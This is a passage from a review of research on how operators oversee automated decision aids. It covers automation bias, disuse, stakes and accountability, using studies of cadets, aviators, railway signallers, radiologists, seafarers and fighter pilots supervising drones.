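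Experimenters have mostly studied a small range of automation failures. In another of the commentaries, Kanaan and Donmez sorted 93 failures from research on automated driving into the new categories. Eighty-two involved automation entering unexpected or hidden modes, and only two studies used a systemic failure. Skraaning and Jamieson noted that none of the 15 commentaries defended the failures typical of experiments as representative of real work.

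In laboratory experiments, the aid also tends to fail at random. A participant may learn that it is wrong a quarter of the time, but not that it tends to be wrong in a particular kind of weather. Operators who work with the same system for years can sometimes learn such patterns. Random errors give them no chance to use that knowledge, so these experiments may underestimate the value of experience.

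### Whether expertise protects

The nuclear experiment differed from the laboratory studies in its participants, task and failures, so it can't show what the crews' expertise contributed. A cleaner comparison would give novices and experts the same task. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, came closer to this by running three large experiments in which novices did common control-room tasks, then testing formerly licensed operators in a full-scope simulator.

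In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared military cadets with members of the public in an online survey involving a decision aid. They surveyed 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. The public group, which had taken the survey earlier, was 702 people in nine countries who were aged 25 or under and had attended university.

Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. Kahn and colleagues analysed the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the answer against a guide.

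| | Public | West Point cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds analysed | 1,592 | 516 |
| Changed to a wrong answer after wrong advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Did not change to the right answer after right advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The percentages are shares of all these rounds, although the advice was wrong in only about half of them. When the advice was wrong, members of the public followed it about 18% of the time and cadets about 8%. Kahn and colleagues' statistical model, which allowed for age, sex, attitudes to AI and performance in practice, gives almost the same figures.

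The figures in the last row are about the same for cadets and the public, but they seem to overstate how often either group rejected good advice. 45% of all rounds is about 90% of the rounds in which the advice was right, which is far too high to be a plausible rejection rate. The figures apparently include people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. The study is therefore good evidence of a difference in automation bias but offers hardly any evidence about disuse.

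It is also unclear whether military education explains the difference. In five practice rounds, cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public 52%, when guessing would give 50%. Someone who can recognise the aircraft has less reason to give up a correct answer, whether or not they know anything about AI. The difference remained after the statistical model adjusted for practice scores, but five rounds are a crude measure of skill. The two groups also took the survey three years apart, and the cadets received course credit for it.

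Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the source of the advice had been extensively tested as when told that testing was still under way. The public responded about equally to both descriptions. Paying attention to testing brought no benefit in this survey, because advice from the well-tested source was wrong just as often, but an officer should probably still pay attention to it with real software.

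Cadets are also not experienced officers. Most were in their early twenties, and the survey took a median of 12 minutes. Its result suggests that automation bias can differ greatly between groups doing the same task, which is a reason not to apply error rates from the public to the military. The survey can't show how a commander with 20 years' service would respond to an AI's target recommendation during an attack.

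### Seventeen aviators

*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) reports a US Army study of 17 experienced aviators, who had flown an average of about 2,200 hours. In a simulation, they had to handle radio messages, track a target, monitor instruments and manage resources such as fuel, all at once. They could hand any of the four tasks to automation at any time, and a prompt suggested doing so if their performance dropped. The automation was 70% reliable in two of the four five-minute trials and 90% reliable in the other two.

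The researchers asked the aviators how much they trusted automation in general and, after each trial, how much they trusted this system. Neither answer predicted how long they left the automation on. The system's reliability had no detectable effect on that time either.

The type of task was a better guide to whether the aviators handed it over. They handed over resource management on their own initiative in 59 of 68 trials and target tracking in 51, but radio messages in only 25 and instrument monitoring in 24. They were also more likely to follow a prompt when they reported a higher workload. Using the automation improved their scores but did not make the work feel easier.

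The study does not show that professionals ignore reliability. The aviators handled four tasks at once for five minutes, so they may have had little chance to notice whether the automation was right 70% or 90% of the time. With 17 people, the study could also have missed a moderate link between trust and use. Switching automation on is a different decision from accepting a particular recommendation. An aviator who doubts the automation might still hand over target tracking to avoid neglecting the radio.

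Still, the result suggests that a company that asks its operators whether they trust a new aid may learn little about how often they will use it when they are busy. The same caution applies to the nuclear operators' ratings, which Wickens and colleagues wanted to count as evidence for the lumberjack model.

### Signallers at work

Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, studied Automated Route Setting (ARS), which people had used for years. ARS sets train routes on parts of the British railway and decides which late train should go first. Signallers watch it and step in when they expect a poor decision. They can keep ARS from controlling a section of track, or set a route before it does.

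The researchers observed 21 signallers, all with at least five years' experience of ARS, at four control centres. They made 24 observations of 90 minutes each, recording the signaller's activity every five seconds, and gave each signaller a questionnaire about ARS.

On average, signallers spent 48% of their time only monitoring, 9% intervening and 22% on things unrelated to signalling, such as chatting or making tea. Most of the rest went on planning and communication. Individuals differed widely, even at the same workstation and time of day. Time spent intervening ranged from 1% to 19%, and one signaller chose not to use ARS at all. Another intervened much more in one session than in the other, although the trains were reportedly running smoothly both times.

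Signallers who intervened less than their colleagues at the same workstation were more likely to say they trusted ARS and understood how it worked and why it made its decisions. In laboratory studies, reliability usually has the strongest influence on trust, but Balfe and colleagues found that understanding had the clearest link with behaviour. One reason may be that all the signallers used the same highly reliable system, so reliability could not explain much of the difference between them.

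The groups in this comparison were small, with eight signallers who intervened little and five who intervened often. The researchers also made 57 comparisons, covering 19 statements for each of three kinds of activity. Chance alone would produce about three significant results, and they found nine. The overall pattern is therefore more convincing than any single answer. It doesn't establish that understanding the system caused signallers to intervene less, because those who rarely intervene may be more inclined to believe they understand it.

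Trust was linked to behaviour among the signallers but not among the Army aviators. The signallers had had years to match their opinion of the automation to what it did, while the aviators were judging a system they had used for minutes. If that explains the difference, trust measured at the end of a short experiment is a particularly poor guide to reliance at work.

The signallers also seemed to monitor selectively, rather than gradually losing track of the system as operators are usually described as doing. They tended to sit up and watch closely around the time of an intervention, and to sit back when they expected little to happen. None left the workstation for longer than three minutes. However, an observer sat nearby recording what they did, and no serious failure occurred in any session, so they could have been less attentive in an ordinary week.

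ARS does not show which route it is about to set, so the signallers had to predict its decisions to correct them in time. An officer who receives a recommendation can check it after it appears. The signallers therefore relied much more on knowing how ARS usually behaves, which participants can't learn in a two-hour experiment.

Balfe and colleagues treat every intervention as disuse of the automation, but some may have prevented a bad decision, which would make them correct rejections in the terms used for decision aids. The observers did not record which interventions helped, so a signaller who intervened often may have been either too distrustful or unusually good at spotting trouble. Researchers could test whether each intervention helped by simulating the same traffic with and without it and comparing the delays.

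## Real costs of error

The nuclear crews and the Army aviators worked in simulators, where a mistake harms nobody. An officer whose mistake could sink the ship has a much stronger reason to look for it, but may also prefer the choice that would be easier to defend at an inquiry. Checking more should help operators tell good advice from bad, but preferring defensible choices may lead them to follow or overrule the aid with no better idea of whether it is right.

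### Paying for accuracy

The simplest way to imitate real stakes in an experiment is with money. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and let them decline to answer. Some participants could consult an AI, which got almost all of these questions wrong. In one experiment with 843 people, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one.

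The financial incentive led participants with access to the AI to consult it on an average of 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. Their share of correct answers rose from 11% to 16%, and they declined 8% of the questions instead of 2%. Participants who had the same incentive but no AI declined 41% and got 27% right. By these figures, participants with both the incentive and the AI lost about six cents a question on average, although declining every question would have cost them nothing.

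The advice was nearly always wrong, so a participant who rejected all of it would also have scored better, and the experiment can't show whether payment improved anyone's judgement. Vasconcelos et al. (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, likewise found that people followed wrong advice less when they could earn a larger bonus, and concluded that overreliance is partly a strategic choice. But money does not eliminate overreliance. In a paid experiment by Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024), reported in *Trust and reliance on AI*, people followed AI advice that contradicted their own assessment, which often left them and others worse off.

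In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2025) found that higher stakes can even make people worse at rejecting wrong AI advice. Fifty-two online participants diagnosed an invented bone disease in creatures made of blocks, first alone and then with an AI that was right in 28 of 40 cases. One group could earn a £1.50 bonus and read that the disease was mild. The other could earn £4.50, had to be more accurate to keep it, and read that the disease was life-threatening. With the AI's help, the high-stakes group took longer over each diagnosis but followed wrong advice more often. When participants had been right alone and the AI was wrong, the median participant kept the right answer 42% of the time with low stakes and 33% with high stakes, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

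In the low-stakes group, people who took longer over a case had roughly three times the odds of keeping a right answer when the AI disagreed (an odds ratio of 3.09). Johnson writes that with high stakes, longer deliberation went with more deference to wrong advice, but in the statistical model extra time made almost no difference (3.09 × 0.32 ≈ 1). Either way, a manager who saw operators spend longer on each recommendation could not infer that they were catching more errors. Johnson suggests that uncertain people under pressure may have passed responsibility to the AI, but the experiment did not measure this.

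### Imagined danger

Researchers can describe a danger to participants more cheaply than they can pay them. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka asked 70 students to imagine flying an aircraft that suddenly shook and smelled of smoke. The flight computer indicated that the first engine was on fire, while the gauges showed that the second was failing. Each student made 18 choices, as the stated reliability of the two sources and the distance to the nearest airport varied. The students generally followed the more reliable source, and the distance to the airport made no difference.

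Risk affected students' choices when one option looked safer. In a nuclear reactor version of the experiment, with 61 students, one source recommended an emergency shutdown and the other indicated that all was well. Students tended to choose the shutdown regardless of which source recommended it, and this tendency was much stronger when a leak could harm the public. The source's reliability did not change this effect of risk. Skitka describes this as a bias towards action, but it may have been sensible. Suppose gauges that are right 80% of the time indicate overheating, and a computer that is right 90% of the time does not. If their errors are independent and overheating was as likely as not beforehand, there is still a 31% chance that the reactor is overheating. Losing electricity for a few hours is a minor harm compared with that risk.

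Described danger can also lead people not to use an algorithm. In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023) found that the more serious the consequences, the more often people avoided an algorithm, even though this lowered their chance of success. This need not conflict with Johnson's result, since choosing not to use an algorithm is different from rejecting one of its recommendations.

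*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) made the danger much more vivid. Participants played drone operators after being reminded that their errors could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with symbols for enemies or civilians, and then had to remember the symbol on one of them. A humanoid robot that described itself as fallible agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. Participants could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

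The 135 people in the first experiment were right 72.1% of the time before hearing from the robot. When it disagreed, they reversed 58.3% of their identifications and 61.9% of their decisions about whether to fire, and their accuracy fell to 53.8%. The 423 people in a second experiment reversed 67.3% of their identifications, according to the Houston Herald.

The robot made people's decisions much less accurate, but they did not follow it blindly. They were more likely to reverse wrong answers than right ones. If they had reversed both at the same rate, they would have ended up right only about 46% of the time. Those who changed their answers had also been less confident initially. People never found out who had been right, so they could not learn that the robot was guessing. If it had been more accurate than they were, switching would have been the better response to a disagreement.

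The experiment shows that a grave story doesn't stop people from deferring to bad advice. It had no harmless version of the task for comparison, so it doesn't show whether the gravity made people more or less deferential. Holbrook and colleagues wanted participants to feel the seriousness of the decision and did not try to reproduce military targeting. People who had first identified civilians were less likely to switch than people who had first identified enemies, which suggests that participants took the story seriously.

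People may also treat advice about facts differently from advice about ethics. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical military decisions, participants often questioned whether a robot had any moral authority, and none wrote that they followed it blindly. However, people's written reasons are weak evidence of how the advice affected them.

### Virtual danger and a watching audience

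Hoesterey and Onnasch built a virtual world where people work at a height and can fall if they make a mistake. *Manipulating situational risk in human-automation research* explains that experiments on risk are scarce because risk is hard to create ethically. In a later experiment in this world, 65 people repaired transmitter masts on another planet, either half a metre or 70 metres above the ground. Before stepping onto a ramp, they had to diagnose the atmosphere and apply the right protective coating. If they applied the wrong coating, the ramp cracked, and anyone who did not retreat in time fell for a second and a half.

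About half of the participants had an aid that gave a complete diagnosis, and were told to verify it. At 70 metres they checked more of the relevant readings than they did near the ground, and took 42.6 seconds per repair instead of 38.7. But even at 70 metres they checked less than the other participants, whose aid only narrowed down the possibilities. The complete diagnosis was always correct, so there were no errors for the extra checking to find. The researchers also excluded three people who never checked, and participants' sense of danger faded during the session.

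Researchers can also tell people they will have to account for their decisions. Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, gave 52 undergraduates a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were accountable for their performance.

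Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found only one other published study of accountability with automation, by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in 2000. That study also found that accountable people made fewer errors. In both studies, the researcher was present as an authority figure. Wilkins therefore told 20 people playing a computer simulation that they would be interviewed afterwards, and another 20 that nobody was collecting data. The two groups played differently, so accountability may work without a supervisor in the room, but nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

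Accountability had a less clear effect on professional pilots. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making pilots accountable did not significantly affect their performance in a flight simulation, but pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check the automation, in which case telling other pilots that they are accountable would achieve little.

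The effect of accountability also depends on the audience. Wilkins cites a review by Lerner and Tetlock in which accountability helped most when people learned of it before deciding and did not know their audience. A ship's mate usually knows who will ask the questions. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla note in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that accountable people often work harder and decide better, but that anticipating what someone else prefers can make their decisions worse. A mate who expects the company to ask why the ship left the recommended route has a reason, unrelated to the storm, to stay on it.

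### Blame for following and overruling AI

Several experiments have measured whether accepting or rejecting an AI's advice is easier to defend. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked US adults to judge a doctor who had harmed a cancer patient with either a standard or an unusual dose of chemotherapy. An AI had recommended one of the two doses, and the doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment and added German adults, as well as 248 German doctors because German courts rely heavily on medical experts.

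| What the doctor did | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Gave the standard dose, against the AI's advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Gave the unusual dose, as the AI advised | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Gave the unusual dose, against the AI's advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

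(The published figure for German doctors in the third row is 60.07, an obvious misprint.)

When doctors gave the same dose, US adults scored those who went against the AI's advice lower than those who followed it, by 1.22 points in 2020 and 0.42 points in 2023. Tobia and colleagues had predicted that the incentive to accept AI advice would strengthen as AI became more common. These figures suggest that it weakened, although the two surveys recruited people differently. The incentive did not disappear, and rejecting the AI's advice to give an unusual dose offered no clear protection in any group.

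Jurors may be harsher on a doctor who misses something that an AI found. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people judged hypothetical lawsuits. When a radiologist had missed a brain bleed without using AI, 56% sided with the patient. When an AI had also missed the bleed, 50% did, or about a third if participants were told how often the AI missed abnormalities. When the AI had found the bleed, nearly 75% sided with the patient.

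In a follow-up with 282 mock jurors, the radiologist again missed a bleed that the AI had flagged. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that nearly 75% found a failure in the duty of care when the radiologist read the scan once, but only 53% did when the radiologist had also read it before seeing the AI's result. The extra reading reduced blame even though the radiologist made the same mistake. Reading the scan first without the AI may also help radiologists catch more errors, as answering before seeing the advice seemed to do in the alien experiment. But if a hospital introduced this step mainly to protect itself against lawsuits, radiologists might rush the first reading.

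Baird, one of the researchers, says that the consequences of disagreeing with AI discourage radiologists from doing so, and that patients then undergo unnecessary tests. The experiments make this plausible, but they measured how people judge doctors and did not test doctors' own decisions. Unlike the participants, real jurors would hear expert witnesses and discuss the case together.

### When the costs justify a check

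Most of the earlier calculations counted every error equally. Let *a* be the average cost of following wrong advice and *b* the average cost of overriding right advice. Compared with accepting everything, oversight saves *a* whenever the operator rejects wrong advice and loses *b* whenever the operator rejects right advice. With r, h and c as before, it lowers the expected loss when

(1 − r) × c × a > r × (1 − h) × b

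With r = 0.99, h = 0.9 and c = 0.6, this becomes 0.006a > 0.099b, so following wrong advice must cost more than 16.5 times as much as overriding right advice. (This leaves out the cost of the operator's time.)

Stakes can change the operator's behaviour as well as the costs. The table shows four hypothetical operators with the same aid. The last two columns give the net saving per 1,000 recommendations, in multiples of b.

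| Operator | Hit rate | Correct rejection rate | a must exceed | Saving if a = 20b | Saving if a = 100b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 90% | 60% | 16.5b | 21 | 501 |
| Checks better | 90% | 80% | 12.4b | 61 | 701 |
| Rejects more of everything | 80% | 80% | 24.8b | −38 | 602 |
| Accepts more of everything | 98% | 20% | 9.9b | 20 | 180 |

Getting better at telling wrong advice from good helps whether accepting wrong advice is 20 or 100 times as harmful as rejecting good advice. Simply rejecting more advice, good and wrong alike, does net harm at 20 times but is worthwhile at 100. The operator who accepts almost all advice can most easily show a net benefit from checking, because they reject so little good advice, but their benefit is the smallest when errors are very serious. Employers should therefore ask how large the benefit of a check is, as well as whether there is one.

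*a* is an average over all the aid's wrong recommendations, so the worst possible error does not determine it alone. Suppose one wrong route in 1,000 would lose the ship, at 10,000 times the cost of a needless detour, and each of the others would cost about as much as a detour. Then *a* is only about 11b, too low to justify checking every route at the original rates. Checking would be worthwhile if the officer could identify the routes near dangerous weather and check only those.

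An error may also have different consequences for the operator than for everyone else. A missed brain bleed harms the patient equally whether the radiologist agreed with the AI or overruled it. But in the Brown experiment, jurors sided against the radiologist about one and a half times as often when the radiologist had overruled the AI. A radiologist who worries about lawsuits will therefore give too much weight to *b* and follow some alarms that they would have dismissed after a careful reading.

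### Substitutes for real stakes

Researchers can't ethically give a ship's crew wrong advice in a hurricane to test whether the mate objects. They also can't simply compare dangerous work with safe work, because employers may assign more experienced people or more staff to the dangerous work.

In a field trial, researchers can randomly assign the aid or its display while errors still have their real consequences, but they have to wait for errors to happen. If a serious error occurs in one decision in 10,000, and a new display halves that rate, a trial needs roughly 470,000 decisions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Trials therefore often have to measure something more common, such as how often people check the aid's advice, but changes in that measure may not match changes in serious errors.

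Simulator tests can put a career at stake without endangering anyone. Airline pilots and nuclear operators already have to pass such tests to keep working, and an examiner could have the decision aid give a wrong recommendation. But people taking a test expect trouble and know that an examiner is watching. Their results may show how well they can check an aid when it matters to them, but probably not how often they check it during routine work.

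Incident records come from ordinary work, where errors have real consequences. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, uses case studies to trace failures of oversight to users, technical design and organisations. Such cases can't show how the same people would have behaved with less at stake. Researchers could partly test this by recreating an incident in a simulator and randomly varying whether the session counts towards the crew's qualification.

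## Ships and unmanned aircraft from simulator to operation

Researchers have tested decision aids with naval officers at a desk, seafarers on a simulated bridge and fighter pilots in a simulated cockpit, and occasionally on a vessel at sea. These settings resemble operational work more closely than most of the student experiments do. But few of the studies measured how often people rejected wrong advice. Most recorded how long people took, how hard they had to think, or what they thought of the software.

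### Choosing between routes

Routing software can offer several routes and leave the choice to the navigator. If one route is 900 miles long and burns 50 tonnes of fuel, and another is 950 miles long and burns 45, the software shows both because neither is better on both counts. It drops a 960-mile route that burns 52 tonnes, because the other two are shorter and burn less fuel. Engineers call the remaining routes *Pareto-optimal*.

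*Experimental Validation of a Multi-objective Planning Decision Support System for Ship Routing* (Macesker, Pattipati and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments, funded by the US Office of Naval Research, on an aid of this kind. One compared types of graphics, and the other varied time pressure. Combining tables and graphics made the task less mentally demanding, but only when people had enough time to decide. This fits the Recommender experiments, where showing more of the aid's reasoning did not make up for a shorter time limit.

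In an earlier master's thesis, *AI-Augmented Decision Support Systems*, one of the co-authors, Uziel (2020), described a similar experiment. Forty students at the US Naval Postgraduate School, most from the Marine Corps or Navy, chose routes in 60 scenarios. Each student used one of three displays. The simplest had a map and a table of figures for each route. The second also used AI to simulate each voyage in uncertain weather and added a chart of the probabilities. The third added a chart of the trade-off between fuel and distance.

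| | Map and table | With probability chart | With probability and trade-off charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per decision | 30.2 | 25.8 | 39.4 |
| Pupil diameter (mm) | 3.45 | 3.22 | 3.61 |
| Share of gazes on the table of figures | 78% | 68% | 50% |

People took longest with the fullest display, and the difference between the other two could be due to chance. Uziel concluded that the middle display was the least demanding because pupils widen with mental effort and were narrowest with that display. This evidence is weaker than it looks because pupils also respond to screen brightness, and the analysis treated more than 100,000 measurements from about 40 people as independent. Users of the middle display almost never clicked on its probability chart.

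Uziel set no time limit and did not score whether people chose a good route. Scoring would have been difficult, because none of the routes is simply wrong if the figures are right. Hit rate and correct rejection rate don't apply to a choice between a shorter voyage and a cheaper one.

The laboratory findings do apply if the software's figures are wrong. A navigator may compare five routes carefully without noticing that the software calculated all five from an old forecast. Choosing among routes offers little protection against a mistake they all share, though it can feel like a check on the software. Several participants asked for information that would have helped them catch this kind of mistake, such as the AI's confidence level for each route's figures. They also noted that the display didn't show the ship's speed.

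Macesker and colleagues found that people gave a lot of weight to features of the situation that the planning algorithm considered only indirectly, and that their rules of thumb varied with the scenario. A navigator who passes over the route the algorithm ranks best may therefore be adding something the software lacks, which a study would miss if it counted every such choice as disuse.

### Seafarers on a simulated bridge

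Zoubir, Gruner and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy aweigh*, came closer to working conditions. Twenty experienced seafarers in a professional bridge simulator had to plan voyages of two to five days that would use as little fuel as possible, while also keeping watch and avoiding collisions. Another 48 seafarers planned the same kinds of voyage online without keeping watch. Everyone used three tools: an ordinary digital chart, an aid that suggested routes, and a version of the aid that let them edit its suggestions.

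| Average rating | Simulator: chart | Simulator: suggestions | Simulator: editable suggestions | Online: chart | Online: suggestions | Online: editable suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usability (0 to 100) | 41.7 | 59.8 | 64.2 | 44.4 | 55.1 | 57.4 |
| Trust (1 to 7) | 3.9 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 3.9 | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| Sense of autonomy (1 to 6) | 3.5 | 4.1 | 4.7 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 4.4 |

(The simulator figures come from 18 people, because a technical fault spoiled two questionnaires.)

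Seafarers found the aid easier to use than the chart but did not trust it significantly more until they could edit its routes. This pattern held both on a web page and on a simulated bridge, but being able to edit raised trust about three times as much in the simulator. One possible reason is that seafarers in the simulator also had to keep a watch. The two groups also differed in experience, and trust was only one of nine ratings the researchers compared.

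The 66 seafarers who gave usable answers preferred to have software gather and analyse information, and people choose the route and act on it. On a scale from 1 (a person) to 6 (a machine), gathering information scored 3.9 and analysing it 4.0, while choosing scored 2.8 and acting 3.0. The 2014 meta-analysis behind the lumberjack model located the most hazardous step in automation at the same point, between analysing information and choosing what to do. The seafarers' preference doesn't show that they would make better decisions with the work divided this way.

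The interviews show more clearly what seafarers would check. Sixteen of the 20 seafarers in the simulator talked about access to the underlying data. Some compared the aid's routes with the raw wave heights to work out how it had planned them. Eleven mentioned missing information, such as how recent the weather data were. The officers of El Faro had failed to understand this about their own software. Zoubir and colleagues suggest that seafarers see checking data by hand as part of their job and trust an aid more when they can do it, even though it makes the aid slower to use. Some of the seafarers, however, complained about having to double-check.

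At least one check found that the aid had suggested a route through the Strait of Messina, between Sicily and the Italian mainland, without accounting for the pilot the ship would have to take on there. Twelve seafarers also warned that the aid might propose routes they would not sail, which could be dangerous if a less experienced officer accepted them. The researchers reported only ratings and opinions, although they could have measured how seafarers handle an error that nobody had planted by counting how many people accepted the Messina route.

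*Supporting Intelligent and Trustworthy Maritime Path Planning Decisions* (2014) reports that an automated planner for coastal waters reduced the time needed to produce a route. Saving time is useful to a busy officer, but the result doesn't show whether the officer would notice a bad route.

### Supervising collision avoidance

Navigators have less time to think when avoiding a collision than when avoiding a storm several days away. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues tested how well 34 navigators understood a system that steers a ship away from other vessels and shallow water. The navigators looked at 16 traffic situations, which varied in complexity and in how much the system revealed about its decisions, planned actions, reasoning and inputs.

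The navigators had better situation awareness with more transparency and did not report a higher workload. Complex traffic generally made the situation harder to follow, but with transparency it no longer affected how well they understood the system's reasoning. They took longer to understand the system's decision when the display also showed the reasons for it. The researchers therefore urge care in using such displays when time is short.

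In the Recommender experiment, by contrast, students reached a correct decision about a second faster with the fuller display. One likely reason is that the students had to work out the answer whatever the display showed, and the extra information made that easier. The navigators only had to understand a decision that the system had already made, so an explanation gave them more to read. Supervising a real ship is more like the students' task if the supervisor works out independently whether the system's manoeuvre is safe, and more like the navigators' task if the supervisor only tries to understand the manoeuvre.

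The navigators' task was to interpret the system, not to detect its mistakes. *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, the dissertation that includes this experiment, describes how the researchers observed and interviewed 11 navigators and designed the display with five. That is a good way to find out what navigators want to know, but testing whether this information helps them intervene would require another experiment that includes both right and wrong manoeuvres. In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026), participants accepted or declined proposed manoeuvres, but the task did not evaluate their performance or reaction times.

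Seafarers often say they would not simply follow an AI decision-support system. Jirak and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, showed 66 seafarers and nautical students images of ships meeting at sea. About half were captains or officers of the watch. Participants described what they would do, then saw a simulated AI assistant's recommendation and the importance it had given to speed and rudder. Most disagreed with the statement that they had changed their plans after seeing the recommendation.

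The assistant was always right, and the participants' own answers generally matched the expected ones, so they had little reason to change their minds. The result can't show whether they would have resisted a wrong recommendation or accepted a right one after making a mistake themselves. Only 66 of the 166 people who opened the survey finished it, so people with stronger views about the technology may also be overrepresented.

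In written comments, they worried that faulty sensors or false satellite positions would produce bad advice, that the assistant would handle single encounters better than a sequence of them, and that junior officers would stop judging traffic for themselves. Their trust ratings were almost the same for a simple encounter and a crowded, ambiguous one. Officers should probably trust an assistant less in the crowded encounter, unless experience shows that it handles both equally well.

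### Trials at sea

Ships have carried experimental routing aids for years. Uziel describes a 2012 trial in which two US destroyers and a supply ship used software that combined forecasts of waves, wind and currents. The software showed potential to save fuel compared with sailing the shortest route. The trial used real ships and forecasts at sea, but it measured fuel savings, which a ship can achieve on average even if its officers rarely notice when a particular route is dangerous.

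More recent work concerns what an unmanned ship should do before a person can take over. The International Maritime Organization is drafting a code for such ships. According to *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025), the draft requires a ship's automation to recognise when conditions go beyond what its designers allowed for, alert the operator and enter a safe fallback state. The operator must be able to override the automation at any time, and the automation may not change the voyage plan without approval.

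The researchers built a fallback system around a vision-language model, an AI model that takes in pictures and text. Conventional collision avoidance works from the positions and movements of objects, so it can steer round a small boat without recognising that the boat's flag means divers are in the water. The vision-language model receives a camera image marked with a few short, safe paths and either picks one or keeps the vessel where it is.

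On 40 harbour scenes, this system's manoeuvres matched people's judgement more often than those chosen by simple geometric rules, and kept the vessel further from fires. Models that answered in under ten seconds interpreted the scenes nearly as well as slower ones. The full sequence also worked in a live harbour run. The system raised an alert, the vessel manoeuvred cautiously, and an operator took control with a joystick.

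If a master needs several minutes to arrive and understand the situation, such a system could provide that time by stopping the vessel safely. But nobody checks the fallback manoeuvre before it begins. The designers reduce this risk by restricting the AI to short movements that other software has already found to be clear of obstacles. This restriction works even if the operator never looks at the screen.

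The harbour run showed that the equipment and the handover can work together. Measuring how often an operator notices a bad manoeuvre would take many runs, some of them with bad manoeuvres, and the result would also depend on how many vessels the operator was watching. Christensen and colleagues cite a controlled study by Veitch and colleagues in which people did worse when supervising three vessels than one, and in which having 20 seconds to respond instead of 60 affected how well they took over. Christensen and colleagues know of no published demonstration that one person can supervise several vessels acceptably in realistic conditions, although that arrangement would save shipping companies the most money.

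### Pilots and groups of drones

In air combat, a pilot may soon have to supervise several unmanned aircraft while flying their own aircraft. Laboratory research suggested that such groups could be subject to the *pull-down effect*, in which people who find one component of a system unreliable also lose trust in the reliable ones. A pilot who stopped using four drones because one had failed would be disusing the three that still worked.

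*Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) describes a test of this effect by Lyons and colleagues at the US Air Force and two contractors. Thirteen experienced fighter pilots flew six missions in an immersive cockpit simulator. In each mission, they monitored four drones for errors and chose one to strike a ground target. In four missions, one drone was unreliable. This did not significantly reduce the pilots' trust in the other three, although they found the unreliable one more work to deal with.

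Lyons recommends testing theories in realistic settings and with people other than students wherever possible. That is good advice, but as with the nuclear crews, expertise was not the only difference from the laboratory, so it may not be why the laboratory finding did not appear. The result also does not rule out a pull-down effect among pilots, because a simple comparison within a group of 13 people has a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is large, around 0.85 standard deviations or more.

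Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, had 14 military pilots and 14 people with little or no flying experience direct four drones against enemy air defences in an F-16 simulator. A tablet showed the system's confidence that each of five signals came from a real target and not a decoy. Participants were to treat confidence above 80% as a recommendation to attack, but could first check the readings from the individual drones.

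In two of the four missions, the scores were misleading. Unlike the other studies, this one included wrong recommendations, a way to verify them, a competing task in some missions, and a record of how often people complied. Its main purpose was to validate a trust rating that participants entered during the flight. Even this design does not show how pilots would behave after hundreds of hours without an error.

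Pilots can also reject an aid completely. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports that in earlier tests by DARPA, the US military's research agency, at least one pilot switched off an AI assistant before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him.

### When the AI plans better than people

In 2025, the US Air Force ran a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), in which companies built AI tools for battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation. The participants were military personnel doing tasks close to their own work, though the tools did not control real operations.

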